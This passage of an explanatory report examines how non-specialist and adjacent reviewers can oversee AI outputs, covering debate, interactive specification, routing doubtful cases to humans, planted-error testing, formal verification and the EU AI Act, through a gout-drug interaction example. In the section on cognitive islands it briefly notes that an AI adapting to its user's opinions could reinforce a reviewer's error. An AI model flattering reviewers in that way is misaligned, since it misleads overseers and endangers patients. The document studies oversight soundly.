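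Debate also rewards the more persuasive side. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which two AI advisers who disagreed looked for the exact source of their disagreement, and either could change its answer. On very hard exam questions, AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate.

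This may be a good way to get right answers, but it leaves the judge with less to do. Jiang and colleagues show that when the advisers usually reach agreement, final accuracy depends mostly on the advisers and very little on the judge. They also assume that the advisers are honest, and define the problem so that at least one starts with the right answer. If both advisers overlooked the azathioprine, a cardiologist who relied on their agreement would overlook it too.

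### Asking smaller questions before the work begins

In all of these methods, the person judges an existing answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) instead involves the person before the AI does the work. Its example is someone who wants a website but doesn't know how to specify one. The system divides the project into small parts and asks the user a few simple questions about each, mostly to choose or rank options. It uses the answers to decide what to ask next, then writes a detailed specification.

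To test the system, the researchers wrote descriptions of 37 websites and measured how many of the listed requirements appeared in the finished specification. With GPT-5, the system's specifications included 67% of the requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation and 48% with no conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain over ordinary conversation, from 36% to 55%.

However, an AI model that had the full description of the website simulated the users in this test, and another model did the grading. Real non-specialists may not know what they want in such detail. Only one real person took part, working through ten cases, and their specifications also improved as they answered more questions.

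The experiment also did not measure error detection. People know best what they want from a website, but whether allopurinol is safe with azathioprine doesn't depend on what the cardiologist wants. Asking small questions would help with the gout plan only if the system identified azathioprine use as something to ask about. Zhou and colleagues say their method is not meant for safety-critical work without expert oversight and warn that it could build on an early misunderstanding.

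The design lets users answer any question with "don't know", so they can easily mark the limits of their knowledge one small point at a time. This option is relevant to the third claim of domain-bounded vigilance, that reviewers don't notice when they have left their specialty. An experiment could put the same option next to each line of a treatment plan and record whether cardiologists choose it for the lines they go on to misjudge.

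### Who is missing from the sandwich

Almost everyone in these experiments was a distant reviewer, often by design. Bowman and colleagues dropped the two participants who knew too much or read too fast. For their first study, Recchia and colleagues originally hoped to recruit only people with no professional experience in medicine or law. Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few members of the public would know. These choices suit researchers who want to imitate a future in which AI systems know far more than any person. But as a result, none of these experiments tested adjacent reviewers as a group, even though adjacent reviewers are the people most likely to be asked to approve an AI's work.

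Results for reviewers with no related expertise may not carry over to specialists in neighbouring fields. A cardiologist might gain more than a layperson from a debate about gout, because they can follow and check the argument. But they might gain less if they feel competent enough to ignore it, like the overconfident participants in He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's experiment. Researchers could test this by having cardiologists and rheumatologists review plans from both specialties with no help, with an AI defending its own plan, and with a second AI criticising it. Comparing the two groups on the gout plans would show how far the cardiologists still fell short of the rheumatologists.

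Another weakness is that the specialist's verdict, the standard for judging whether non-specialists succeeded, was better established in some studies than in others. In Recchia's second study, one specialist wrote the Lojban questions and another checked them, and specialists also verified the answers in law and surgery. In Bowman's experiment, the 90% figure for experts was an estimate by the people who compiled the exam questions. Carro and colleagues based their true statements on reliable sources but did not ask specialists to check them.

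Even careful specialists make mistakes that a strong model may not. If a specialist's solution to a physics problem contains an error, anyone who uses it to grade a human reviewer will mark the reviewer down for approving a model's correct answer.

This problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 20 are wrong, while the specialists' answer key is wrong on 40 other questions. The model and the key will disagree 60 times, and the model will be right in 40 of those cases. Scored against the key, a perfect reviewer who flagged only the 20 real errors would appear to have caught just a third of the model's mistakes, while a reviewer who had memorised the key would appear to have caught them all.

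Researchers can partly avoid this by planting errors in answers that several specialists have verified, so that they know what is wrong. In medicine, they could also wait to see what happens to patients. But planted errors may be easier to notice than the ones a strong model makes itself, some of which the specialists may have made too.

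## How can review be organised when no reviewer covers the whole subject?

Unlike the researchers in those experiments, a hospital that uses an AI system to draft treatment plans has no answer key, and it may have nobody who knows every field a plan touches. It can still decide who checks which part, what help reviewers get and how to combine their verdicts.

### How an outsider can judge a specialist

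Philosophers have studied a similar problem, in which someone who knows little about a subject has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two approaches, settling the issue yourself or assessing how reliable the experts are. Alvin Goldman chose the second because the first is so unpromising for someone without training in the subject. His *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence an outsider could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals (including credentials), signs of bias, and track records. Each kind of evidence works differently when the expert is an AI system.

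An outsider usually can't check an expert's premises or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests watching how two experts answer each other instead. If one rebuts every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing much. They are weaker still from a language model, which can answer almost any objection immediately in confident prose.

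Agreement is worth something only if the other experts might have disagreed. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. When the guru is wrong, so are they, and a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. A second expert's agreement is extra evidence for a claim H only if

P(second agrees | first believes H, H true) > P(second agrees | first believes H, H false)

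The invented specialist from the first section, who caught 70% of errors and flagged 10% of correct outputs, left errors in 3.6% of the outputs they approved. If a second, independent specialist with the same rates checked those outputs, 1.2% of the outputs both approved would contain errors. But if the second specialist approved 85% of the errors the first had missed, the figure would fall only to 3.4%.

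AI judges seem to share many of their errors, as the guru's followers do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models that grade answers against written criteria with two cheaper models that return only probabilities. When the cheaper models were most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time for one and 86.5% for the other. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. Passing uncertain cases from a cheap model to a language model therefore saved money but did little to improve accuracy. Even with ideal settings, it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

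"Wrong" here means different from the human raters' labels. On criteria with a graded scale, the AI judges agreed with each other more than with those labels, so some of the shared errors may come from noisy labels or from the raters' unwritten conventions.

Credentials show that other experts think someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is its score on a test such as a medical exam. But a doctor who passes the exam has usually also worked with patients, whereas the system's score is evidence only about the kinds of questions on the exam.

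On bias, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI developers have a similar interest in favourable evaluations of their own models.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the prediction was right. AI systems are easier to test this way because they can answer thousands of old questions in an afternoon, and an organisation can compare the answers with what happened. However, the questions have to be of the right kind, and a new version of the model may not perform as well as the old one. Some outcomes also stay hidden. If a patient's bone marrow failed weeks later, perhaps nobody would connect it with the gout plan.

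Track records help most in fields where outsiders can recognise success. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls these fields "obvious" and the rest "subtle". Anyone can tell whether a mechanic has fixed their car, but most people can't easily tell a good proof in number theory from a bad one. Outsiders can sometimes judge a subtle field through an obvious one that depends on it. For example, working reactors are a reason to trust nuclear engineers, and therefore the particle physics they rely on. A subtle field with no such link is a "cognitive island", where only experts can recognise experts. Nguyen's likeliest examples are morality and art, though there may be no perfect islands, as Nguyen accepts.

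On an island, people with mistaken beliefs, even careful and honest ones, can end up reinforcing their mistakes because they tend to choose advisers who share them. An AI system that adapts to its user's opinions could similarly reinforce a reviewer's wrong idea about gout. Patients visibly recover or get worse, so medicine is not an island, but those results may come too late for a reviewer who has to approve a plan today.

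### Should an adjacent reviewer judge at all?

The cardiologist is not a complete outsider, and may prefer to judge the gout plan directly. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, argues that experts who do this should usually be much less confident. A trespasser is an expert who judges questions in another field without the evidence or skills to do it well. One example is the chemist and double Nobel laureate Linus Pauling, who promoted very large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment.

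Ballantyne considers three defences that trespassers may offer: that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that their own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. A cardiologist could hardly call rheumatology irrelevant to gout, and evidence from one field rarely settles a question that draws on several. Ballantyne answers the more tempting claim about skills much as Kilov does, saying that skills often fail to transfer even between similar problems. Ballantyne adds that people with no track record in the new field can't tell whether their skills have transferred.

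Some of Ballantyne's own evidence is more encouraging. In a 1991 study by Samuel Wineburg, historians and school students interpreted conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but historians with other specialties did better than the students. Similarly, Schunn and Anderson's social psychologists did better than undergraduates at general research skills. Ballantyne also uses the Dunning-Kruger effect to explain why trespassers don't notice their mistakes, but the later work by McIntosh and colleagues weakens that explanation.

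Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, reply that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that outsiders must also know how and to whom to defer. A cardiologist who knew this might judge the diagnosis and the choice of gout drug, then ask a pharmacist to look at the list of medicines. This is close to Ballantyne's own suggestion that people should perhaps never trespass alone. But the cardiologist has to realise that the list of medicines is what to ask about.

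### Several reviewers instead of one

If no specialist is available, an organisation could have several outsiders check each output. Suppose there are four, each with the invented hit rate of 30% and false-alarm rate of 10%, and a flag from any of them is enough to stop an output. If they make their mistakes independently, then

errors caught = 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

correct outputs flagged = 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

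Other rules for combining their verdicts give different results:

| Reviewers | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 70% | 10% | 1.8 |
| One outsider | 30% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Four outsiders, one flag is enough | 76% | 34% | 1.1 |
| Four outsiders, two flags needed | 35% | 5% | 1.2 |
| Four outsiders, average suspicion | 59% | 10% | 1.5 |

If one flag is enough to send an output back, the panel catches slightly more errors than the specialist, but it also sends back about 310 of 900 correct outputs, compared with 90 for the specialist. The panel does better if each member rates how suspicious an output looks and the organisation averages the ratings. Under the bell-curve model, sensitivity (d') then grows with the square root of the number of reviewers, so four outsiders together have twice the sensitivity of one, and six would match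 the specialist.

Shared blind spots remove much of this gain. Suppose catching 60% of the errors requires knowledge that none of the four outsiders has, and each outsider catches 75% of the rest. Each still catches 30% of all errors, but if one flag is enough, the four together now catch only 40%, and they still flag 34% of the correct outputs. A fifth outsider with the same blind spot would catch almost no additional errors. Four cardiologists reviewing the gout plan could share a blind spot like this, and replacing one of them with a pharmacist would probably help more than adding ten more cardiologists.

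An organisation could also divide the work so that each reviewer checks only the part in their own field. *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy* (Nguyen, 2018) discusses the philosopher Elijah Millgram's worry about arguments that cross several fields. A decision about how to shield a nuclear reactor may start from particle physics, pass through chemistry and end in engineering, so no single person can check every step. Each field also has its own exceptions, which people easily miss once the argument moves to the next one.

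The gout plan could fail in this way. The dose of allopurinol is normal for gout, and the dose of azathioprine may be normal for the condition it treats. Two specialists who each saw only their own drug would both approve. Someone who knows how the parts can interact has to see the whole plan.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Having several people check everything takes a lot of work, and if the AI is usually right, most of that work changes nothing. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a way to involve people only where they are likely to help. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker made 50 attempts to rate each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, searching the web each time. The researchers measured its confidence as the share of valid attempts that gave the most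 common rating. When this share was 62% or lower, human raters decided instead.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human raters, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

People helped because they were more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low. The human majority was right on 71.3% of these sentences, and the AI on 60.5%.

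The researchers also tried nine kinds of assistance on these sentences. When the AI was right, individual raters who saw search results and quotations, but no verdict, were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, the two groups did about equally well. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, did not help.

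Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs were faster than people with the full article and about as accurate. People who saw an AI's explanation were also faster but missed more errors. The researchers had asked the AI to justify each answer whether or not it was right, so a more neutral explanation might have done less harm.

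Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% could come from practice rather than the quotations, because Jain and colleagues collected the assisted ratings later, from a pool that included people who had already taken part. In a third round, raters working without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Routing without assistance reached 90.3% in that round, and the quotations no longer made a clear difference. Showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

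Routing also leaves many errors unchecked. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in the 1,638 sentences it was confident about. No person judged those sentences, so even the best method left all 125 errors in place, about three-quarters of the errors that remained. An AI system could be equally confident about the gout plan. An organisation would also need to check a random sample of confident answers, if only to find out how many are wrong.

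The raters were crowdworkers without particular skill in fact-checking, and the researchers did not match them to subjects. A hospital would want to route plans by subject as well, sending doubtful gout plans to a rheumatologist rather than to the next free doctor.

### Writing specialists' judgement down

When specialists are scarce, they could write down their standards once, and an AI judge could apply them many times. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this. The company interviews specialists about real AI answers and turns their reasoning into written standards. Other specialists then apply the standards to a set of examples, and the company adjusts an AI judge until it reproduces their verdicts.

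They tested the method on AI answers about the news. The judge sorted the cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flagged outlets under state control. Two specialists who had not helped write the standards agreed well on the types, scoring 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Against the specialists' final labels, the judge scored 0.81 on F1, a different measure that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones.

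The researchers also asked two AI coding agents to write their own standards. The agents' agreement with the specialists about which sources were bad was 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the judge that used the specialists' standards. However, the agents had to guess what the specialists meant by a bad source and had no labelled examples to learn from. The result therefore shows that the specialists' standards were hard to guess, but not that they were better. All the researchers work at Forum AI.

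Goldfarb and colleagues have not yet validated a judge for factual accuracy, the quality that matters most for the gout plan, and they say that each new field needs its own specialists and standards. Written standards also cover only what the specialists thought to include. A rule to check for azathioprine before approving allopurinol would always catch the cardiologist's mistake, but it would miss a dangerous combination that nobody had listed.

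An AI judge also needs to see the right documents. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges with and without the source material the answers were supposed to follow. In one dataset, the judges' accuracy, averaged across wrong and correct claims, was 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Guessing would give 50%. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but using it did not make up for the missing source.

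In one test, the judges found 98% as many errors with the most relevant 11% of the source as with the full text. This is useful when documents are long, but only if the right passages are selected. A program that searched the patient's notes for passages about gout might leave out the line about azathioprine, and a human reviewer who relied on the same passages would miss it too.

### Testing reviewers and letting them pass

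An organisation can test how good its reviewers are by planting errors in some of the outputs they check. The errors have to look natural. Irons and colleagues edited their wrong answers to match the correct ones in format and level of detail, so that people couldn't spot them by appearance. Specialists would have to write any errors that take specialist knowledge to spot.

If 2% of outputs contain a planted error, someone who reviews 50 outputs a day will see about 20 planted errors in 20 working days. Twenty in each field would usually be enough to distinguish a hit rate of 70% from one of 30%, but not from one of 60%. The organisation would also have to remove every planted error before anyone acted on the output.

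The results would help the manager from the first section, who took 120 flags among 1,000 outputs to mean that only about 33 were wrong. With the true hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the number of wrong outputs W satisfies

120 = 0.3W + 0.1(1,000 − W)

which gives 100, the correct answer. The estimate is sensitive to small mistakes, though. If the test had put the hit rate at 25%, the manager would have estimated 133 wrong outputs, and at 35% the estimate would have been 80.

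Reviewers also need a way to say that they don't know. Jain and colleagues let raters choose "Can't confidently assess", but asked them to try to avoid it and counted it as a wrong answer. That makes sense when measuring accuracy, but an employer who did the same would encourage guessing. Suppose the employer instead gives one point for a right verdict, takes away four for a wrong one, and gives zero for referring the case to someone else. A reviewer with probability p of being right can expect p − 4(1 − p) points from giving a verdict. This is positive only if p is above 80%, so reviewers do best to refer any case where they are less than 80% sure.

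Letting reviewers decide when to refer a case works only if they feel unsure about the cases they would get wrong, and their doubts may be less reliable outside their specialty. Some referrals should therefore be automatic. A hospital could send every plan for a patient on azathioprine to a pharmacist, however confident the first reviewer feels.

### When a computer can check the work

In mathematics and software, a computer can sometimes do the checking. A person or an AI system writes a claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from the rules. People who rely on the result need to trust the checking program and know that the formal claim means what they think it means, but they don't need to follow the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

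In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, an extreme case of work that no single reviewer can cover. The company reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, did the work in 24 days and exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

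Specialists still have to check that the theorem's formal statement and definitions are right, because a computer will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But they have far less to read, and they no longer risk missing a mistake deep in the proof.

Software makes it easier to see what a formal claim leaves out. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, also from October 2026, describes proofs that Claude models wrote about 123 software libraries. Some of the proofs show that certain single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't rule out a crash on a larger input, or a wrong answer from a program that runs without crashing.

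A hospital could similarly use a computer to guarantee that no approved plan combines a full dose of allopurinol with azathioprine. It would then need a rheumatologist's or pharmacist's knowledge of the interaction only once, when writing the rule, instead of each time it reviewed a plan.

### Legal duties and fading skills

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, the system's design must allow those people to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for many uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations should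 therefore check the current text for the date that applies.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two reviewers who each caught 70% of false matches would together catch 91% if their mistakes were independent, while two who each caught 30% would catch 51%. The second pair might not be competent enough to meet the requirement.

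The Act does not say how to measure competence in each field that a general-purpose system covers. A hospital could argue that a senior cardiologist is competent to oversee an AI system that drafts all kinds of treatment plans. Testing whether the cardiologist catches errors planted in plans from each specialty would provide better evidence of competence than seniority does.

Even specialists may not stay competent. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people need practice to stay skilled at overseeing an AI system, and that the system takes that practice away. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out. This is an opinion article and gives no measurements of lost skill.

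In a 2025 study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. They looked only at procedures that doctors performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in doctors' workloads could explain some of the fall.

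If specialists lost skill, the gap between them and adjacent reviewers would narrow, but most of the remedies for that gap would also weaken, because organisations need specialists to take referrals, write standards, plant errors and check formal claims. The World Economic Forum article recommends practising regularly without AI, much as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. Specialists could get some of that practice by judging a share of cases before they see the AI's answer, and their employer could use those verdicts to check whether their unaided accuracy was falling.
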